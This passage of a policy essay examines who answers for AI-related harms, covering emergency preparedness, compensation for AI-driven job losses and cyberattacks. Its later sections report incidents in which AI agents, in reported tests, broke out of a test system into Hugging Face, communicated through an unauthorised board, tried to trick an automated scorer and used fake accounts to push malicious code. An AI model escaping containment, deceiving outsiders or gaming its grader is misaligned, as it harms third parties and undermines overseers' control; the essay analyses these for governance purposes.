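| Claims paid by mid-2025 | About 12,000, for a total of about $5.4 billion | A few dozen |

The older programme had paid nearly half of the claims it had decided. About 60% of those awards came from settlements in which the health department had not concluded that the vaccine was to blame, so the awards don't show that vaccines caused all those injuries. The Covid programme had paid fewer than one claimant in 200. Many claims were still undecided, and others had failed because people missed the deadline, lacked medical records or could not meet the demanding standard of proof.

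The Covid scheme gave manufacturers the certainty they wanted, but left much of the risk with the people who were vaccinated. They had taken the vaccine partly to protect others, often at the government's urging, so they had a strong claim to better treatment.

The United States had used a fairer arrangement in 1976, when insurers refused to cover a vaccine against swine flu. Congress let injured people sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers, and let the government recover the money from any manufacturer that had been careless. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid roughly $90 million. The law gave claimants a defendant that could pay and still gave manufacturers a reason to be careful. If legislators shield AI developers, the 1976 law would be a better model than the Covid scheme.

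### What preparing for AI would involve

Governments can't prepare for an AI emergency if they don't know what developers have built. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three emergencies the US government could face: a system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, or someone uses a released model to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, some of the developer's employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper proposes regular government interviews with such employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, and auditors stationed inside AI companies, like the inspectors at nuclear plants. It also calls for an emergency unit, written plans and regular drills.

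China has gone further in including AI in its general emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Guidelines issued in September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into four levels of severity.

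Zhang and colleagues consider the first two phases underdeveloped because China's existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They would require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to the safeguards they will add if a model passes a set threshold. They compare these measures to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. But a developer's safeguards can't protect a hospital from someone using another company's model, so a government also needs plans for when prevention fails.

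Chatham House, a London policy institute, treats the response to Covid as the kind of failure that AI planners should avoid. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that crises rarely create institutions from nothing. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and powers to respond to the financial crisis. In 2020, the World Health Organization could not make countries cooperate, and they argued over where the virus had come from and which experts to trust.

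The Chatham House paper calls for giving AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies, drafting international agreements in advance and setting up direct lines between governments. It also recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions, with courts and public scrutiny to prevent abuse. Automatic powers are risky because a badly chosen condition could shut down a harmless service that hospitals depend on. A safer rule would require officials to decide within hours of the condition being met, and to publish their reasons.

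These proposals and the British findings suggest six things that a government should have done before an AI emergency:

| Act | Evidence that the government did it | British failure before or during Covid |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for several kinds of AI emergency | A current plan covering, for example, cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control | Planned almost entirely for influenza |
| Put someone in charge | A named minister and unit with staff and a budget | Responsibility scattered across many bodies |
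| Get information from developers | Interviews, inspections and incident reports that reach people who can act | Too little testing to see how far the virus had spread |
| Decide beforehand when and how to intervene | Written triggers, and legal powers that courts can review | Entered the first lockdown with no strategy for leaving it |
| Rehearse, then fix what goes wrong | Dated exercise reports, and proof that the repairs were finished | Did not learn enough from earlier exercises |
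| Strengthen essential services | Working backups, repaired networks and spare capacity | Health and social care already close to full capacity |

Each act leaves dated evidence, so an inquiry can judge a government by what it did before the harm. A government that had done all six might still suffer a serious attack, but would deserve little blame. Documents alone should not count for much, since Britain had plenty in 2019. The health ministry in the hospital example fails on the last act, however good its plans were, because it knew about the weakness and put off the repair.

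The US government did better on the third act in 2026 by arranging early access to new models. Its record on the fourth is harder to judge because the framework for that access was still unpublished in October.

### Where the comparison fails

Laboratory accidents are possible, but most new diseases come from animals, and governments can only watch for them and respond. AI models come from companies that a government can inspect and regulate before any harm occurs. A failure to prepare for AI is therefore less excusable in one respect, because officials have an extra way to prevent the harm. The company may also be at fault, not just the government.

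Developers can also withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, whereas nobody can recall a virus. This difference disappears once someone has stolen or downloaded the model. Wasil and colleagues therefore want the government to make sure that developers have protections against theft in place before they build powerful models.

The case for shielding vaccine makers from liability does not carry over easily to AI developers. Governments asked the vaccine companies to work quickly, ordered the doses and urged nearly everyone to take them. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to build and when to release it, and they do so to make money. A developer that builds a system on government orders during an emergency would have a better claim to protection, if the government compensates anyone the system injures.

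AI also changes much faster than the risk of a pandemic. Hallett recommended that governments reassess their emergency strategy, and hold a national pandemic exercise, at least every three years. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues described a scenario to plan for, in which an AI system might hack its way out of its developer's secure research space. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test system and into another company's database, a much milder version of that scenario. A government that wrote its first AI plan in 2024 and followed a three-year cycle would not yet have been due to review it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects developers to retest their models at set trigger points, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. Governments could review their emergency plans at the same points.

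## Who should bear the cost of jobs lost to AI?

In about 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and driven their fees down from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The judges accepted that the masters had lost money, but held that a competitor who takes away business fairly commits no legal wrong. A clerk whose employer switches to an AI model is in much the same position, and usually has nobody to sue because no one skipped a safeguard or ignored a warning.

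When AI replaces a worker, most of the worker's loss is someone else's gain, unlike the loss from an attack on a hospital. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk earning $50,000 a year with an AI subscription costing $5,000 a year. The clerk loses $50,000 a year until they find another job, the firm or its customers gain $45,000, and the developer takes in $5,000. Learned Hand's formula doesn't help here, because the only sure precaution would be not to sell a better tool. Economists often point out that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nothing makes them do it, so the problem is one of remedial responsibility from the start.

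### Developers, governments and employers

Developers profit from the change, so the beneficiary-pays principle gives them some duty to help. They also predicted it. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). OpenAI's Sam Altman said customer support jobs would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

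Forecasts of job losses do not by themselves put developers at fault. A developer must also have acted carelessly, and selling something useful is not careless. But the forecasts make it hard for developers to say later that they had no time to plan help for the workers affected.

The argument from profit also has a limit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. If the gains from AI are divided similarly, a scheme that charges only developers will miss most of them.

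Governments have a duty because they run the schools, the tax system and unemployment insurance, and can reach workers in every industry. Governments may also have encouraged the job losses. Daron Acemoglu and two other economists calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. With such a difference in tax rates, a firm may automate a job even if the software is no better than the worker.

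A government may not act on its duty. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the problem, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

Employers decide which jobs to cut, and they receive the savings first. American law requires little of them in return. Larger firms must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but no federal law requires severance pay. Employers can blame competition, as Young's factory owners did, but a charge on all employers would answer that objection.

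### How many jobs has AI cost?

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a November 2026 report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that Raimondo co-founded, produced the report. The researchers found that the gap came from employers not hiring people, rather than laying them off. They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could explain part of it.

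The size of the gap depends heavily on how one draws the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, extended the 2015 to 2019 growth trend in finance, information, and professional and business services, and found about 3 million jobs missing. Levanon rejects the idea that technology firms had simply over-hired, because the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall. But a shortfall from a trend doesn't show what caused it, whichever years one uses to draw the trend.

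Call-centre employment data are similarly hard to interpret. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, found employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after eight straight quarters of annual decline. The firm says only that the decline "coincided with" the rise of chatbots, but it also found that other white-collar work in middle-income countries kept growing, which counts against a general slump as the cause. Yet outsourcing employment in the Philippines was still rising, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The Philippine figures cover a wider industry than call centres, so the two findings could both be right.

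The evidence is stronger for young workers. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses payroll records for millions of Americans, found no economy-wide displacement. But it found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap remained after excluding technology firms and after accounting for interest rates. It shrank after controlling for education, and some of it emerged before generative AI, so the paper calls its findings descriptive rather than causal. A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), found a 12% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries, and attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

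Unemployment figures show much less of an effect from AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in benefit claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May, although claims by college-educated workers in those occupations had risen.

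These results may be consistent, because a graduate who can't get a first job in software may take one in a shop. A second Census paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Danish data come closest to separating AI's effect on employment from other causes, because official surveys record which firms use AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that didn't use it. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11% further behind the firms' own earlier growth trend than employment at the non-adopters. The entire gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Adoption accounted for only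 about a quarter of the employment decline in AI-exposed industries. These results don't prove that AI caused the decline, since a firm may adopt AI and stop hiring as parts of the same plan.

Other comparisons of firms have produced conflicting results. In *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, Kharazian (2026) reported that American firms spending heavily on AI increased their staff by 10% over two years, based on data from Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending. However, these firms were already growing faster than others.

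*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) studied job postings after Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code, its programming agent. It measured each firm's exposure by how closely its share price had moved with the use of AI agents. Firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower growth in job postings over the six months after the release, mostly in non-senior jobs. This measure picks out firms that investors linked to agents, and those firms may have had other reasons to slow hiring.

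### Charging for a loss nobody can trace

With evidence like this, a lawsuit over a lost job would probably fail even if legislators created a right to sue. If the Danish figure held everywhere, AI would have caused only about one job loss in four, so workers would face the same problem of proof as the families bereaved by Covid. They would also have to identify which model caused the loss, and a firm may use several.

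Governments can't rely on employers to report which jobs were lost to AI. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and hardly any firms answered yes in the first year. Firms would have even less reason to answer yes if doing so cost them money. Layoff notices also leave out jobs that were never opened because of AI.

A levy on all developers avoids the need to trace each lost job to a particular developer, just as Superfund charges a company whose type of waste is at a site. Estimates of the damage run from almost nothing to 3 million jobs, so the total damage is not a sound basis for setting the rate. A levy tied to developers' revenue or profits, and presented as a contribution from those who gain from AI, would be more defensible. Developers should also have to publish what work people use their models for, because legislators need this information to decide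 whether to raise the levy, and publishing it costs little.

### Unemployment insurance

The United States has charged employers for layoffs since the 1930s, whether or not the layoffs were wrongful. Employers pay a payroll tax that funds unemployment benefits, and states generally set a higher rate for firms whose former workers have claimed more, which economists call experience rating. Workers qualify only if they lost their job through no fault of their own, but they don't have to show why the employer cut it.

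States cap the unemployment insurance tax rate, so employers don't always pay the full cost of their layoffs. A firm already at the cap pays nothing extra for laying off another worker, and other firms subsidise the layoff. The economist Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that this subsidy accounted for about 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs, which suggests that employers respond to what layoffs cost them.

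Experience rating raises a firm's unemployment insurance tax when it lays off workers, but most of the evidence on AI and jobs is about hiring. A firm that never replaces the clerks who leave doesn't owe any extra tax. The graduate it would have hired usually can't claim unemployment benefits, because states require a record of earlier earnings. Raising the tax on layoffs might even make firms more reluctant to hire.

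### Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, a separate programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Taxpayers, rather than importers, paid for the retraining and longer income support it offered. Groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had contributed importantly to their losses. Workers who lost the same kind of job to a machine got only ordinary benefits.

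Evaluations differ on whether Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, has worked. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar people claiming unemployment benefits. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group, partly because many had spent a long time in training. Mathematica put the program's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

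The economist Benjamin Hyman got a much better result in 2018. Some Labor Department investigators approved more petitions than others, and chance largely determined which investigator a group of workers got, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their advantage in annual pay had disappeared by the end. His comparison is more convincing because the people who choose to retrain may be those with the worst prospects.

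The programme also insured some older workers' wages. If they took a worse-paid job, it paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. A later study by Hyman and two colleagues found that the insurance got people back to work sooner and paid for itself. Wage insurance would suit many former call-centre workers. Revelio Labs found that half of those who moved on in middle-income countries ended up in other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Wage insurance would not help a graduate with no earlier wage to insure.

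Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade, lapse in July 2022. If it is revived for AI, it should cover everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, because it would be harder to show that a chatbot caused a layoff than that imported steel did. This would cost more, but officials would not have to guess which clerks lost their jobs to software.

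### The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund

The American coal industry paid more directly for harm to its workers. Miners disabled by coal dust claim first from the company responsible. If no responsible company can pay, a federal trust fund does, using a coal tax of $1.10 a ton for underground mines and 55 cents a ton for surface mines, capped at 4.4% of the price. Congress also made claims easier to prove. If a miner has a disabling lung disease and worked underground for at least 15 years, the law presumes that the work caused the disease unless someone shows otherwise.

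The tax never brought in enough, so the fund has borrowed from the US Treasury in nearly every year since 1979, and Congress wrote off about $6.5 billion of its debt in 2008. Then coal production fell while former miners still needed benefits, and bankrupt companies left the fund with more claims. Taxpayers have ended up with much of the bill that Congress meant the industry to pay.

AI companies' revenue is likely to grow as they replace more work, so a levy on it should not shrink as the coal tax did. The coal tax's early shortfall is the more relevant warning, because a legislature that sets a low rate to avoid hurting a young industry may find it hard to raise the rate once the industry is powerful. The presumption doesn't transfer well to AI, because doctors can at least diagnose a lung disease, while a clerk who lost a job to AI looks the same as one who lost it to high interest rates.

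### Levies, wealth funds and the companies' plans

Developers have published their own proposals. In October 2025 Anthropic released a set of policy ideas, grouped by how severe the disruption turns out to be. For almost any scenario, it listed training grants and tax incentives to retain workers. For larger losses, it listed a version of trade assistance for workers displaced by AI, and taxes on computing power or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. For the most extreme cases, it listed wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic offered these as ideas to study and did not promise to support them.

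OpenAI's plan followed in April 2026 and included taxes on automated labour, a public wealth fund and safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The Decoder noted that the plan also included higher capital gains taxes for top earners. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. In the free-market magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) welcomed the idea of benefits that workers can take from job to job, but dismissed much of the rest as old ideas that had already failed.

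It helps that both companies have publicly accepted that governments might tax AI to support workers, but neither company's plan requires it to pay anything until legislators act. The money already committed is much smaller. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, whose partners include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Amazon and Microsoft, began with more than $500 million for training and other programmes. Divided among 1.5 million missing jobs, $500 million is about $333 per job.

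A levy on AI use is easy to collect from a developer that runs its own models, but it falls as heavily on helpful uses as on harmful ones. The Stanford payroll study found that young workers' employment fell mainly where AI substitutes for human tasks, and was flat or rising where it complements them. Under a levy, a hospital using a model to check scans would pay the same rate as a firm using one to avoid hiring. A tax on automated labour would focus on the harmful uses, but it would need a legal definition, and firms would rearrange their work to fall outside it. Taxing profits from AI avoids both problems, though companies can shift profits abroad. None of these taxes would easily reach a firm that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers.

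Evidence from 2026 suggests that safety nets that expand automatically when the unemployment rate rises might not expand when workers need them, because young people were losing access to good jobs without a clear rise in unemployment. A better trigger would include hiring and pay among new workers.

A wealth fund would give the public a share of the gains without anyone having to prove a loss. Alaska has run one on oil money since 1976 and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. A national fund of $1 trillion that paid out 4% a year would provide $40 billion, or only about $118 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The same $40 billion would give 1.5 million displaced workers more than $26,000 each. A fund would therefore provide slow and small help to the people who lose most, unless legislators direct the money to them. It would also make the government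 a shareholder in companies it regulates, much as the offshore drilling regulator collected oil revenue before the Deepwater Horizon spill.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that creating jobs should take priority over giving people cash. According to Irwin and Brown, he proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This would help the graduates whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover, and people wouldn't have to prove that AI caused their unemployment. But displaced programmers might not want these jobs or be good at them.

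### What a 3% levy would pay for

In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models could go to the government for redistribution. One convenient measure of the cost of supporting displaced workers is California's maximum unemployment benefit of $450 a week, ordinarily available for up to 26 weeks. That comes to $11,700 per worker, not including retraining.

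OpenAI reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. A 3% levy on $34 billion would raise about $1 billion a year, enough to support 87,000 workers. Those revenue figures are old for such a fast-growing industry, so the table works backwards to the revenue that the levy would need:

| Workers supported | Cost at $11,700 each | Annual AI revenue needed at 3% |
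|---|---|---|
| 375,000 | $4.4 billion | $146 billion |
| 1.1 million | $12.9 billion | $429 billion |
| 1.5 million | $17.6 billion | $585 billion |

The last row uses the Burning Glass and RAISE US estimate, and the first row takes a quarter of it, borrowing the Danish share for illustration. The middle row uses McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade, or 1.1 million a year. That estimate includes the effects of other kinds of automation and broader economic trends, so AI companies could fairly object to paying for all of it. Counts of missing jobs also overstate unemployment, because many of the people whom firms didn't hire will have found other work.

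The levy looks even weaker when applied to a single job. The firm that replaced its clerk pays the developer $5,000 a year, so a 3% levy raises $150 a year. At that rate, covering the clerk's $11,700 would take 78 years. The levy can work only by also collecting from the developer's many customers who replace nobody. The firm saves $45,000 a year, and 26% of one year's saving would cover the whole cost. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices, most of that saving passes to its own customers, and only a broad tax can collect it from them.

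## Who answers for cyberattacks by or with AI?

Cyberattacks usually leave records of who knew about a weakness and who could have fixed it, whereas a clerk who loses a job to software can rarely prove which company's product was the cause. The 2017 WannaCry attack did not involve AI, but it is a useful example because a software maker, a foreign intelligence agency and a public health service all contributed to the same loss.

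### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locks computers and demands a ransom, hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used the flaw for spying for more than five years, and told Microsoft about it only after losing control of its hacking tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. The American and British governments eventually blamed North Korea for the attack.

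The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not the specific target. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to switch WannaCry off on the evening of the attack.

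Leaving out the attackers, four parties could have prevented some or all of this:

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What prevention would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Its hacking tool, and whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw | The flaw, for years | A source of intelligence |
| Microsoft | Windows and its repairs | The flaw, by March 2017 at the latest | The work of writing a repair, which it did |
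| Department of Health | National standards and checks on trusts | Two reviews in July 2016 had warned it about cyberattacks | A system for checking that trusts had made repairs |
| NHS trusts | Their own computers and firewalls | Alerts in March and April had asked them to install the repair | Staff time and some disruption |

The NHS trusts had the easiest remedy. Every infected organisation was running a version of Windows that it had not patched or that Microsoft no longer supported. Some had an excuse, because their scanners and other medical equipment ran Windows XP, which only the equipment's suppliers could update. But most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for two months, and better-managed firewalls would have protected both kinds of machine. The head of the National Audit Office said that the NHS could have prevented this "relatively unsophisticated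 attack" with basic IT security, according to *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

The Department of Health's failure was more serious because it affected every trust. Before the attack, the NHS's IT body had inspected 88 trusts, and none had passed. The IT body had no power to make them fix anything, and the department had no formal way to find out whether trusts had followed the alerts. On the day of the attack, officials set up a reporting system and told trusts to report by midnight. They did this in a day, so the cost can't have been a good reason for not doing it earlier.

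Taxpayers and patients bore the loss. The National Audit Office reported that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom and that nobody had calculated the cost of the disruption. In 2018 the department estimated the cost at £92 million, most of it for IT work after the attack. Microsoft had made the flawed software, but its patch gave it a strong defence against any claim over the Windows 7 machines. The NSA had no such defence, because it had left hospitals around the world exposed for years to keep its hacking tool. But an American court would probably have treated the decision to keep the flaw secret as discretionary, as one treated the delay in protecting the New Orleans levees.

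### OpenAI and Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. Nobody outside the company was using the models, so OpenAI had no separate deployer or customer to share the blame with.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the decisions that led to the break-in. Staff wanted to measure what the models could do, so they ran the hacking tests with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen. The tests resumed after repairs, and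 within a week agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Fortune (2026) reported in August, after OpenAI executives spoke at a security conference, that the company had discovered the messages in early July and tried to stop agents from posting more. If so, OpenAI restarted the tests knowing that its agents had been communicating without permission, and is more to blame than its later account suggests.

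OpenAI had complete control over the tests and had a warning six weeks before the break-in. It conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have led to a quicker response. But the importance of an agent reaching the internet from a system built to keep it offline was clear without hindsight. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote more weakly that the signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, as quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The difference in wording would matter to a court deciding whether OpenAI was negligent.

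Prevention would also have taken little effort. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in the same test. Using them would have hidden some of the abilities OpenAI wanted to measure, but that was no reason to leave the monitors off, since they could have tracked the agents without restricting them.

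Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident at OpenAI's request. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were trying to trick the automatic scorer into accepting them. Early reports had said the agents were trying to get the answers. OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini, so their report can't show what staff did with the warning in May.

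OpenAI has since required monitoring for tests in which its stronger models can use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Hugging Face's share of the fault is small at most. The agents used passwords that were already exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's software that nobody had reported. A company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, although a court might ask whether Hugging Face should have found the exposed passwords before the agents did.

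The US government's share is harder to assess. Researchers had urged officials for years to make sure that AI companies had adequate controls (Fortune, 2026), but officials mostly focused on the models that companies released. According to Lawfare, they delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, but this did not stop OpenAI from testing it internally. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. A government that checks only released models will miss this kind of incident, and after July 2026 it can't claim that such incidents are unforeseeable.

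Legislators have also left a gap in the criminal law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that the agents' reported actions would probably have broken the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a person had taken them. That statute mostly punishes people who intend to enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could still be liable under the Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be a crime. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, which does not require proof of intent.

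### The British government's test

Mythos 5 tried to plant its malicious code a few days after OpenAI admitted its role, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A human maintainer of the software project caught the code and refused it. The institute had given seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and run it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

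AISI made most of the decisions that allowed this to happen. It gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It switched off the developers' misuse filters, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Some of its instructions were also wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so an agent could not solve the task within the rules.

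AISI also had reason to know the risk. OpenAI had publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and AISI's agents began targeting outsiders on 25 July. AISI had little time to redesign its test in those four days, but it could have postponed it. The institute accepted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It added that these settings were common practice among testers, but American courts rejected that excuse in the case of the tugboat without a radio.

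Preventing the incident would have taken little effort. AISI reported that it already used finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations. Its security team caught the incident through general monitoring and stopped the tests within about an hour.

The institute was more open about its mistakes than governments usually are. It published its first report a week after discovering the incident, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. Staff must now justify internet access each time, software monitors the tests as they run, and the institute designs them differently. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

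### What the developer keeps when a public body removes its safeguards

If the malicious code had caused damage, Anthropic could have pointed out that a government body had allowed internet access and disabled the filters meant to block dangerous cyber activity. This is a good defence to part of the claim, because whoever disables filters should answer for the harm those filters would have stopped.

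But AISI did not remove the model's training, and whether a model will deceive strangers to finish a task depends heavily on how its developer trained it. The models behaved very differently under AISI's conditions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | None |

These figures suggest that the model mattered as well as the test. They are not a fair ranking of the models, because some agents reused accounts that others had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Weaker models may also have behaved well only because they lacked the ability to misbehave. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly,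 it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. These findings make the danger more foreseeable to every developer, but Anthropic remains just as responsible for its own model.

The Shapley formula gives a rough idea of how to divide a loss. Suppose a maintainer had accepted the malicious code and it had caused $10 million of damage. Without internet access, the model would have caused no damage outside AISI. If a better-trained model had misbehaved as rarely as GPT-5.6 Sol, the expected damage would have been about $1.4 million. The formula then assigns $5.7 million to AISI and $4.3 million to Anthropic. The sample is much too small for these amounts to be reliable, but the calculation shows what the parties would argue about. Anthropic's share would be zero only if any other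 model would have done the same damage under the same conditions.

Anthropic's share of the responsibility could be larger or smaller, depending on what it knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, two days after AISI stopped its own test. It found the fourth, which had happened in January, in August.

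Six months before the British test, Anthropic's files already contained evidence that a Claude model could attack real systems during an exercise. It is debatable whether Anthropic should have found that evidence sooner, since its later search covered about 481 million records. But a developer that gives a public body a model with the filters removed should at least search for earlier incidents and report them. The American contractor defence has a similar condition. If Anthropic had reported the January case and AISI had still left internet access open, most of the blame would have shifted to AISI.

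Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI repeated the scenario, but the two organisations disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. Until someone settles this, Anthropic can't use the better results as proof that it has fixed the problem.

Victims would also have had a better claim against the state than the hospital patients have. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held the police liable to a 76-year-old woman officers knocked over while arresting a suspected drug dealer. The police had injured her themselves, whereas in Joanna Michael's case they had failed to protect her from someone else. AISI ran the agents, so a court would probably treat any damage as something the state did. Criminal liability is less likely, for the same reason as at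 OpenAI. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer misuse, and got no immediate answer (*Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*).

### The duty to defend public systems

Governments may not have long to secure their own computers. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

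Many public systems are still weak. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that assessors had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical British government IT systems. At least 228 more systems were so old that the government didn't know how vulnerable they were. Ministers had had warning of the danger since 2017, when the WannaCry attack shut down hospital computers.

WannaCry also suggests that the duty requires giving someone the power to order hospitals to act on alerts and to check whether they have, and testing plans before an attack. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it with local organisations. When the attack came, it was unclear who was in charge, and staff who had lost their email used WhatsApp on their own phones.

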